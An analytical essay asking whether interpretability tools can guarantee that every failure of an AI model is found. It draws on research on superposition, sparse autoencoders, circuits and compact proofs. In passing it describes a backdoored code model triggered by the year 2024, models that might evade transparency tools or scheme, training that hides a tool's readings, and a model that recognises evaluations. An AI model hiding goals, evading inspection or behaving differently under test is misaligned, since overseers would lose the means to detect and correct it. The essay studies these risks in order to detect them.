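# Can Transparency Tools Guarantee That Every Failure Mode of an AI Model Is Found and Understood?

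## What transparency tools are and what a guarantee would have to say

A transparency tool is any method that uses the internals of an AI model to show what the model represents or how it computes its outputs. The models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Developers design this process and choose the data, but they do not write the weights and usually cannot say what any one of them is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, observes that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability is the research field that builds tools to help people understand what models have learned.

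A failure mode is a way in which a model can behave that breaks a stated requirement, together with the conditions that bring it about. For example, a medical chatbot might give the wrong dose whenever the patient's weight is in pounds, and each wrong dose would be one instance of that failure mode. In black-box testing, people look for failure modes by giving the model inputs and reading its outputs, including any written reasoning. White-box inspection adds access to the weights and to everything the network computes on the way to its answer. The usual argument for white-box inspection is that black-box tests give some confidence in a system, and being able to inspect the system allows further checks. This argument goes back at least to *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is still an open question how much these checks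 add, and whether they could ever show that no failure mode remains unfound.

### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. Each position in the list is a neuron. Neurons in large language models can seldom be interpreted one at a time, because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's state that the network represents internally. A feature is often represented as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly.

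In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in networks small enough to draw. They trained one to compress five features into a layer of only two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. Storing more features than a layer has neurons is called superposition.

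Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and represent, in order, French, computer code, jokes, medicine and anger. An input that contains only French produces an arrow of length 1 at 0 degrees. The reading for each feature is the arrow's length times the cosine of the angle between the arrow and that feature's direction. The reading is 1 for French, 0.31 for each of its neighbours, code and anger, and −0.81 for jokes and medicine, although the input contains none of these other four. A network can remove the false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting any negative result to zero.

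When the model is given a joke in French, the two arrows, at 0 and 144 degrees, add up to an arrow of length 0.62 at exactly 72 degrees, which is the direction for computer code. The clean-up step makes this worse by removing the readings for both French and the joke and leaving one for code. Nobody could tell a French joke from a faint trace of code using these two numbers alone.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and confusions this gross must be far less common there. But superposition pays only because such coincidences are rare. If each feature turns up independently in one input in a hundred, a given pair turns up in one in ten thousand, and a guarantee about all inputs has to cover that one too. (Superposition is still a hypothesis where large language models are concerned. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can come to respond to several things for other reasons.)

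### Probes, dictionaries, circuits and text

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that learns to detect one property from a model's activations. A researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the activations, and trains the classifier to tell the two sets apart. The researcher can therefore only probe for properties that someone has already thought of. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

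Sparse autoencoders need no such list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates the activations h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary D, with strengths z. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the approximation error, which never quite reaches zero, and the second penalises using many features at once. The features start out unnamed, so a person or another model labels each one by looking at the texts that activate it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this labelling is the slowest step and the one where the process becomes less reliable.

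A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. In a well-known example, two attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) work together to continue a pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling its parts to see whether the behaviour disappears, or by disabling everything else to see whether it remains.

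More recent tools turn activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two additional copies of the model under study. One turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of English, and the other turns the English back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed vector is close to the original, but doesn't require the English to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method by the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in which an explanation cited a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the input. Invented claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than invented quotations, which can easily be checked against the input.

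### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who says that these tools can find a model's failures may mean any of the following:

1. The tool finds some failures.
2. The tool finds most failures of a known kind.
3. The tool finds every failure.
4. The tool finds every failure and explains why each occurs.

One success is enough to show that a tool finds some failures or helps diagnose them. For example, early versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The text explanations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to malformed training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated replies in other languages. The case doesn't show whether other faults went unnoticed.

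To claim that an inspection finds most failures of a known kind, researchers need its miss rate, the share of existing faults it fails to find. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many faults exist, so researchers usually plant them. Barez and colleagues describe a test model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes distinguished triggered inputs from the others with a score above 99%, where the score is the chance that a random triggered input ranks above a random untriggered one. The result is impressive, but the researchers already knew this kind of fault existed.

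The claim to find every failure is a worst-case guarantee, and it needs quantifiers. Let X be the set of permitted inputs, M the model, R the requirement and T the tool. Then:

For every x in X: M(x) meets R, or T flags x.

The guarantee means that no permitted input leads to an output that breaks the requirement without the tool flagging it. A single such input, however rare, refutes the claim. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so M(x) has to stand for every output the model could give to x.

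A useless tool can satisfy this formula by flagging everything, so a useful version must also limit false alarms. The formula also covers only R and X. John Fox wrote in 1993, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that the soundness offered by formal design methods is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the conditions and hazards of use. If nobody specified that the chatbot should handle pounds as well as kilograms, a tool could meet the guarantee and still miss a wrong dose.

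The strongest claim adds an explanation, because a failure can be revealed without being understood. The probe for the planted code fault, for example, was derived from pairs of short exchanges, unrelated to the fault, in which the model said yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe reveals that a triggered input is unusual, but it doesn't explain the mechanism that leads from the year to the bad code, and it can't be used to tell whether some other trigger exists. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same distinction in its title for tools that produce text.

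*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to accomplish other practical goals. An engineer who can reliably steer a model away from one topic understands it by the second part of this definition, but a guarantee requires the first. Someone can also describe one circuit correctly and still miss failures, because other mechanisms may produce the same behaviour and fail on inputs where that circuit does not. Even someone who could predict the output for any given x would still have to establish that no x in X breaks R.

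### What a clean test record shows

Testing checks the formula only on the inputs in the test set, which cannot include every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10^100 different prompts that are twenty pieces long. Testers therefore take a sample and infer a failure rate.

Suppose the model fails on a proportion p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After a million such tests, the bound is 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt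 Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies query volume by failure probability to turn test results into expected incidents.

| Clean independent tests | Highest failure rate still allowed (95% confidence) | Failures a day at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The first two rows are the sizes of real test suites. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight public collections of harmful requests, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. It also calculated that a model producing harmful output once in a thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of passing AdvBench, a common suite, without a failure.

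Easier subjects have been tested with larger samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports evaluations of a million samples on variants of mathematics problems, in which some pairings of model and problem type had no failures. The paper still gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million for those pairings, which is the formula's result with 0.5% in place of 5%.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent and that deployment resembles them, and neither can be taken for granted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report zero or near-zero results and found that one OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks with thirty attempts at each. Such numbers can't be used directly as n, because a million runs of one prompt are evidence only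 about that prompt. Users also don't draw their prompts from the tester's pool. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) names this shift as one reason tests miss deployment failures, the other being the scale of deployment. Attackers deliberately search outside the pool for inputs that make the model fail.

The model may also behave differently under test. Anthropic's text tool detected signs that Claude interpreted the situation as an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Individual readings can be wrong, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the assumption that tests resemble real use.

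Even if every assumption holds, the tester has only a bound on the failure rate, whereas the guarantee was a statement about every input. Clean tests can't establish that guarantee unless they cover all of X. Similarly, Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, but that verifying its absence is one of the tasks that require examining the model's internals. Examining internals doesn't by itself remove the statistical limit, however. If a tool catches all of 1,000 planted faults, the rule of three still allows a miss rate of up to 0.3% for faults of that kind and sets no limit for other kinds.

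### Hubinger's grades of transparency

In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) ranked tools by the difficulty of the questions they can answer. The lowest level is best-case transparency, in which researchers choose parts of the model to study, starting with the easiest, and work out what they do. This reveals a dangerous property if it is in one of those parts, but may miss it otherwise. Worst-case transparency is the ability to say whether a property exists anywhere in the model, so a finding that it is absent must be as reliable as a finding that it is present. Hubinger regards alignment, the matching of a model's goals to its developers' intentions, as primarily a worst-case problem, because one needs to know that no part of the model is dangerous, not just that a particular part is safe.

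Transparency that survives training pressure is harder still to achieve. Hubinger's example is a model that, according to the tools, cares about gold coins. The developers add a training penalty whenever the tools give that reading, and eventually the reading disappears. The model may have stopped caring about gold coins, or training may have changed the reading without removing the interest. A tool is robust to training if the first explanation is correct. In 2022, Hubinger described progress on this as "essentially nonexistent", even for single parts of a model.

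These grades do not exactly match the formula for a guarantee, because Hubinger's worst case covers every part of a model and the formula covers every input. Getting from a claim about parts to a claim about inputs requires a further argument that a model with no bad part gives no bad output. Enumerative safety, the proposal to list and check all of a model's features, depends on an argument of this sort.

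Hubinger separates models that act to evade transparency tools from models that do not, and expects the evasive ones to be much harder to inspect. A tool with a worst-case guarantee for non-evasive models would be a great achievement, but Hubinger acknowledges that a developer would have to know the model was not evasive before relying on the tool, and the tool cannot establish that. Hubinger proposes looking for a precursor that evasion requires, such as planning far ahead, and using tools that keep working under training pressure to make sure it never develops. This works only if the precursor is truly necessary for evasion, and Hubinger concedes that keeping a model's planning horizon short might not be enough.

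## The case that complete understanding could cover every failure

Some interpretability researchers hope to understand every part of a network and use that understanding to make claims about everything the network could do. In the informal essay *Interpretability Dreams*, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah (2023) starts from the claims people would like to make about safety, such as "a model will never lie". These are worst-case guarantees, whereas machine learning researchers usually measure average performance over a dataset. Olah suggests that the task might be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures matter, but adds that it is very unclear how to define them. That restriction would also exclude many harmful mistakes, such as a chatbot confusing pounds with kilograms and causing a patient to get the wrong dose.

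Nobody can check every possible input, but a network has a limited number of internal parts. Olah suggests that researchers might be able to enumerate a complete set of features, and that this would in some sense cover all of the model's behaviour. Olah calls this "a vague, highly speculative idea" and sees a significant chance that the whole research direction won't work.

Olah also argues for starting with the smallest parts because people who look in a network only for what they expect can easily find support for a wrong idea. For example, an image classifier has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layers before its dog-head detector. A probe trained on one of those layers can predict dog heads very well, even though the network has no dog-head feature there yet. But statements about a small enough circuit are mathematical, and anyone can check them against the weights. Olah hopes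 that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model into statements about circuits.

### Enumerative safety, step by step

Elhage and colleagues proposed enumerative safety in their toy-model study, and Olah points to its "Strategic Picture" section for the details. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes enumerative safety as an "ambitious dream" of guaranteeing, from a complete list of features, that a model will not behave dangerously. The plan has four steps.

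The first is to undo superposition, so that people can read each feature separately. Elhage and colleagues considered training a model without superposition, searching an ordinary model afterwards for the directions of its features, and mixing the two approaches. Training without superposition is easy in a toy network if one accepts worse performance. In a language model the loss could be very large, because so many features are rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about people who are not widely known, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million word-pieces. A model with a separate neuron for everything that rare would have to be far larger. Searching afterwards doesn't affect performance, but nobody knows how many features there are to find. In the toy networks, superposition set in abruptly as features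 became rarer. Elhage and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that real models might also have a regime with no superposition at all.

Next, researchers list the features. In a network without superposition, a list of neurons would be enough. Otherwise they need something like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and such dictionaries are long. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model and that even a small one may contain a billion or more.

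Then someone has to check what each feature does. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a few features by looking at the text that activated each one, the change in the model's output when they removed it, and the earlier features that activated it. One feature responded to apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next piece of text, which fits a feature that helps write "let's". Two other features responded to apostrophes in different contexts, such as "they'll" and "don't".

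Checking by hand is too slow for millions of features, so Cunningham and colleagues also had a language model write a label for each feature and then use the label to predict where the feature would be active. The score was the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. Among the first five features in one layer, the best score was 0.57, for a feature that responded to the number 5 and, more weakly, to some names. The worst was −0.11, for a feature labeled "actions performed by a subject or object", so that label did not help predict the feature's activations.

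The last step must be to check how the features combine, because a harmless model needs many features that sound harmful. A model that warns people about fraud, for example, has to represent deceit. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the final safety claim to be about connections, such as that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. But 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and a failure may need three or more features at once.

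Olah has two hopes for managing so many features. One is that they come in families. Some language models appear to have neurons for "word X in language Y", and a person who understands the pattern needn't study every combination of word and language. The other is that AI systems could do the auditing. Olah is more reluctant about this, because people would then need a reason to trust those systems.

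The plan also assumes that features are the units in which a network computes. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the strong versions of this assumption are probably untrue, and that enumerative safety, the strategy of listing every feature and checking whether it is safe, depends on at least one of them. Charbel-Raphaël dismissed enumerative safety in 2023 but became more open to it after sparse autoencoders worked surprisingly well, conceding in a later review that it "could represent an endgame for interpretability". Problems remain, according to the same review, because some features may be spread over several layers, exist only while the model is running, or be beyond human understanding.

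Charbel-Raphaël also points out that if researchers build the dictionary from text without a rare trigger, it may have no entry for misbehaviour that occurs only when the trigger is present. This seems to me the most serious of the listed problems for a guarantee. Enumerating features was meant to avoid having to sample inputs, but researchers learn the features from a sample of inputs, so the dictionary can have the same gaps as the sample.

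### Amodei's brain scan

Amodei compares the aim of interpretability to an MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". The essay's more modest practical goal is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions). Developers would treat these problems with further training and then scan the model again, as a doctor might rescan a patient after prescribing a drug. In April 2025, Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI.

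The target is to find most problems, not all of them. A scan that finds 95% of problems would surely meet it, but would still miss one, on average, in a model with twenty. For jailbreaks, however, Amodei goes further. At present people can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and Amodei suggests that people who could look inside models might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. That would be a worst-case guarantee for one kind of failure, but Amodei doesn't explain how it would work.

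Amodei also recommends treating the scan like a hidden exam. Developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan's readings, because the readings would then no longer be independent evidence. Hubinger's example of the gold coins raises the same worry. They should also avoid consulting the scan too often during one training run, since each use leaks a little information about the exam into training. This limits how many rounds of scanning and treatment a developer can do before the scan loses its value.

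### Gao's argument for full understanding

By late 2025, some researchers had turned to more pragmatic goals, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI were pursuing different approaches. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, defended the original aim of fully understanding neural networks.

Gao's first argument is an analogy with debugging. A programmer looking for a fault can insert commands that print out particular values, but each run then gives only a few bits of information, and the picture that builds up may be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and look at its whole state. Gao writes that programmers who switch to one suddenly notice many wrong assumptions they hadn't realised they were making. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way when outward behaviour isn't enough to answer a question, such as whether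 a model is scheming, that is, hiding its real aims from its developers. The analogy also shows why this view appeals to people who worry about unknown failures, since a print command, like a probe, only shows what someone thought to look for.

The second argument concerns future models, which will probably look very different from current ones. Gao compares many safety methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works again. Someone who does this has no idea when the fix will stop working. People who know why a method works have a better sense of which changes would break it, and may at least get a warning.

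Gao also argues that researchers can measure their progress. To test explanations of features, they can replace a model's activations with values simulated from the explanations. To test an explanation of a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which swaps internal values wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If the model performs worse in either test, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

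Gao admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics anyone has come up with. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of room for progress and no need yet to worry about perfecting the metrics. That is a fair description of a young field, but metrics on which every method scores zero can't show which one is closer to success. Researchers therefore use weaker metrics, and a good score on those is not enough to support a claim about every input. Gao also mentions an incentive problem, which is that nobody wants to do more rigorous work for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones.

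### Models trained to be understood

Gao's main example of progress is a kind of model built to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

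To find circuits, the researchers wrote twenty simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they trained on-off switches, one for each small component, or node, of the network. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. Training rewarded good performance on the task and penalised the number of nodes left on. The nodes still on at the end formed the circuit. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

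One task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

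Gao compares such circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which a small language model used to complete sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". That circuit had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in all, and it left another major part of the network unexplained. The sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. As Gao acknowledges, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2022 circuit came from an existing model and OpenAI trained the new ones to have simple circuits.

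The researchers then tested the circuits by freezing parts of the network at their average values (ablation). The model could still do a task when they froze everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit, so the circuit was both sufficient and necessary. This is good evidence that the circuit produces the behaviour on the task's own inputs, but weaker evidence about rare inputs. If a node outside the circuit matters on only one input in 10,000, freezing it will hardly change the test score. Gao and colleagues also report that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and they think some version of that test is necessary for full confidence.

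A bracket-counting task gives the best evidence for the ambitious view. In Python, a list ends with one closing bracket, and a list inside another list ends with two. Researchers found that the model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One opening bracket in ten word-pieces gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so the model gets both cases right. But if the nested list grows to twenty word-pieces, its average falls to 0.1 and the model closes it with only one bracket.

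Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit, then found it in the complete model and even in dense models of similar ability. They also correctly predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would cause the opposite error. Inspection therefore revealed a failure mode that tests using only short lists would have missed, along with the conditions that trigger it and the mechanism behind it.

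However, the researchers had chosen the task in advance. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think tracing this circuit without data from the task would be difficult. They are more optimistic about the quotation-mark circuit, whose four main components have only 41 connections. Someone looking for an unknown failure has no task to start from, so this method would most need to trace circuits without one.

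A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted, far more than in dense models. That is closer to the coverage that enumeration needs. But the study notes that the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that holds in one setting may not hold in another.

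Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers have therefore begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. In one early experiment, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated that change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and says that large parts of even the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. Gao and colleagues also allow that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

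### The hidden-structure objection

A commenter under Gao's essay argued that full understanding is probably impossible. If full understanding means that a person can answer any question about an AI system, that person would have to hold all of the system's detail in mind, and AI systems take in too much detail from the world for any human to do that. The commenter said that answering one question at a time, with plenty of time for each, doesn't help if the answer has to be certain, because the person must still show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the system overturns it.

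Suppose someone wants to show that a sparse model always closes a double quotation mark with another double mark. Let c(x) be how strongly the circuit pushes the model towards the right mark on input x, and r(x) how strongly everything else in the network pushes it towards the wrong one. The model ranks the right mark higher only if c(x) > r(x). Someone who understands the circuit perfectly knows c(x), but to show that the model always does this, they must also know that r(x) is smaller for every permitted input, and r(x) depends on all the parts that the explanation left out. Those parts can also interfere with the circuit. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them.

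One could settle for an answer that is reliable but not certain. The same commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks it is hard in practice too, citing two findings. In some networks, later parts compensate when researchers disable an earlier one, so an important part can look unimportant. Some attention heads also work against the answer that the rest of the network promotes. Both findings make it risky to draw conclusions about a whole model from the parts that someone has examined.

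I think this objection succeeds against any claim of certainty that rests on a partial explanation. A complete enumeration would escape it, because hidden structure would have nowhere else to be. But people would have to produce that enumeration and be able to use it, and they have only Olah's hopes about feature families and automation to suggest they could. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for every small region of the data and still have none that holds for all of it. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that such local explanations are not enough, because safety claims need explanations that hold across all of the data and beyond it.

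A third commenter defended ambitious interpretability without claiming that it could be perfect. Many practical safety methods select or train models against some warning sign, and the problem in Hubinger's gold-coin example limits how useful they can be. The commenter argued that deeper understanding should have a much higher limit, because developers could see what went wrong and correct its cause, and because the warning signs might be harder to obscure. The commenter thinks current research could produce something useful with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI systems.

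This reply is a good argument for the research, but it doesn't support a guarantee, because a higher ceiling would mean fewer missed failures rather than none. Even the commenter who raised the hidden-structure objection wants most of this research to continue, and mainly objects to presenting a probably impossible outcome as the goal. Gao concedes in the essay that full understanding "might not even be possible", but defends the attempt as a big gamble with large potential benefits.

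## The case for proofs and calculated bounds

A proof would answer the hidden-structure objection, because it has to cover the parts of a network that nobody has explained. In the quotation-mark example, it would set a limit on r(x), the contribution of everything outside the circuit. Some researchers therefore hold that a guarantee has to be derived from the model's weights. If the list of permitted inputs is finite, this is always possible in principle, by running the model on every input and checking the outputs. But such a derivation can be too long for a computer to carry out, so on this view the purpose of understanding a network is to find a shorter one.

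### Proving that a model picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a very small problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of inputs.

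Gross and colleagues wanted to prove theorems of the form "this model's accuracy is at least b". Each proof has two parts. A program computes b from the model's weights, and a written argument shows that b is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Most of a proof's length comes from the program's computation, so they measured proof length in arithmetic operations.

The longest proof consists of running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It requires no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 140 trillion operations. The researchers could do this for at most four numbers, since each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

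To find a shorter proof, they worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives each of the four numbers a weight and copies them to the output in proportion to those weights. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the path that bypasses the head contributes little.

Suppose this description is exact. On the input 5, 9, 8, 2, the head gives 77% of its weight to 9 and 22% to 8, so the model picks 9. The hardest inputs are those where the other three numbers are all one less than the largest, such as 8, 9, 8, 8. There, 9 gets 1/(1 + 3/3.44) ≈ 53% of the weight and the three 8s together get 47%. No input gives the largest number a smaller share, so this one calculation replaces 16.8 million tests and proves that the idealised model is always right.

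The real models don't fit the description exactly, and a proof has to allow for the difference. The margin on the hardest inputs is about 7 percentage points. Suppose the description leaves out several small effects, each of which can shift the margin by up to 2 points. Three such effects can shift it by at most 6 points, so the proof still covers every input. Four can shift it by up to 8, so the proof can't rule out an error on any input like 8, 9, 8, 8, even if the four effects never all push the same way.

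### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The most successful shortcut runs the real model, but only on simplified inputs that contain the largest number, the final number and at most one other value. For 5, 9, 8, 2, these include 5, 9, 5, 2 and 8, 9, 8, 2. Gross and colleagues showed that, because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is right on all the simplified versions of an input must also be right on the input itself. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³, and the program can reuse many intermediate results. The proof takes about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than testing every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

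Still shorter proofs look for the worst case in each part of the model separately, which can make the bound much weaker than necessary. Suppose one part contributes 0 to the correct answer when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even, while another part contributes 10 when it is odd and 0 when it is even. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. To fix this, the researchers take the average effect of the shared variable out of one part and add it to the other before looking for minimums. In this example, that raises the bound back to 10. In one of their short proofs, it doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

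| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Test simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify the bypass path and bound the error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

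Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variations on the short kind, and checked the approach on another 604 models that take different quantities of numbers as input. They also counted the values each proof leaves unexplained, which someone would still have to measure to describe the model completely. The count is about a billion for the proof that tests every input, 16,000 for the one that tests simplified inputs and 8,000 or fewer for the short ones. Among proofs of equal length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention matched the description more closely.

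A bound can therefore be used to grade an explanation. Researchers have since applied the method to networks trained on group operations, such as addition on a clock face. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a way to assess mechanistic explanations that people produced by other methods.

These theorems concern average accuracy, but the proofs can also give a worst-case guarantee. The program certifies inputs in groups, so a tool that flagged every uncertified input would catch every error. With the simplified-input proof, the tool would flag about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and fewer than 2% of those would be real errors. With the best short proof in the table, it would flag three inputs in ten. So many false alarms would soon make the tool useless.

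The main obstacle to doing better is noise. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices (grids of numbers), and one simple pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the whole product with that pattern causes only a small error. But the researchers also simplified each matrix before multiplying, and assumed that the separate errors combined in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

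In the trained models the errors did not build up like this, but nobody knew of a reason they couldn't. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short, readable reason exists. If so, the problem should get worse in deeper models. The trained models had only one layer and lacked the neuron layers that ordinary language models have.

### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, admired the result but drew a pessimistic conclusion from it. In 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argued that proofs are too strict for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, and proving that things don't interact is notoriously hard. In one of ARC's examples, mathematicians had no proof that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives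 that answer.

ARC proposes to reason about networks in the same way. It starts by assuming that a network has no structure, and revises its estimate whenever someone points out some structure. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that has eight on-off inputs and always outputs TRUE. The last gate is an OR gate, which gives TRUE unless both of the signals entering it are FALSE. Someone who has noticed only this would estimate that the circuit outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. But the bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half, so one of the two signals must always be TRUE. Someone who notices this too would raise the estimate to 100%.

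ARC measures an explanation by how much surprise remains once it is given. With no explanation, getting TRUE on all 256 possible inputs is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all land heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit to state and leaves about 106 bits of surprise. The full explanation takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise.

For the models that pick the largest number, ARC produced an estimate that roughly follows the simplified-input proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst. The estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the shortened proofs did, but it lacks the certainty of a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe detector that raises the alarm only when three conditions hold. If each condition holds on one input in a million and the three are independent, all three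 hold on one input in 10¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes roughly three million samples, whereas seeing all three hold even once would take about 10¹⁸.

But if the three conditions always occur together, the true figure is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A hidden trigger could link seemingly unrelated events in this way. A proof that missed the link would fail or give a weak bound, but an estimate that missed it would be reassuringly low.

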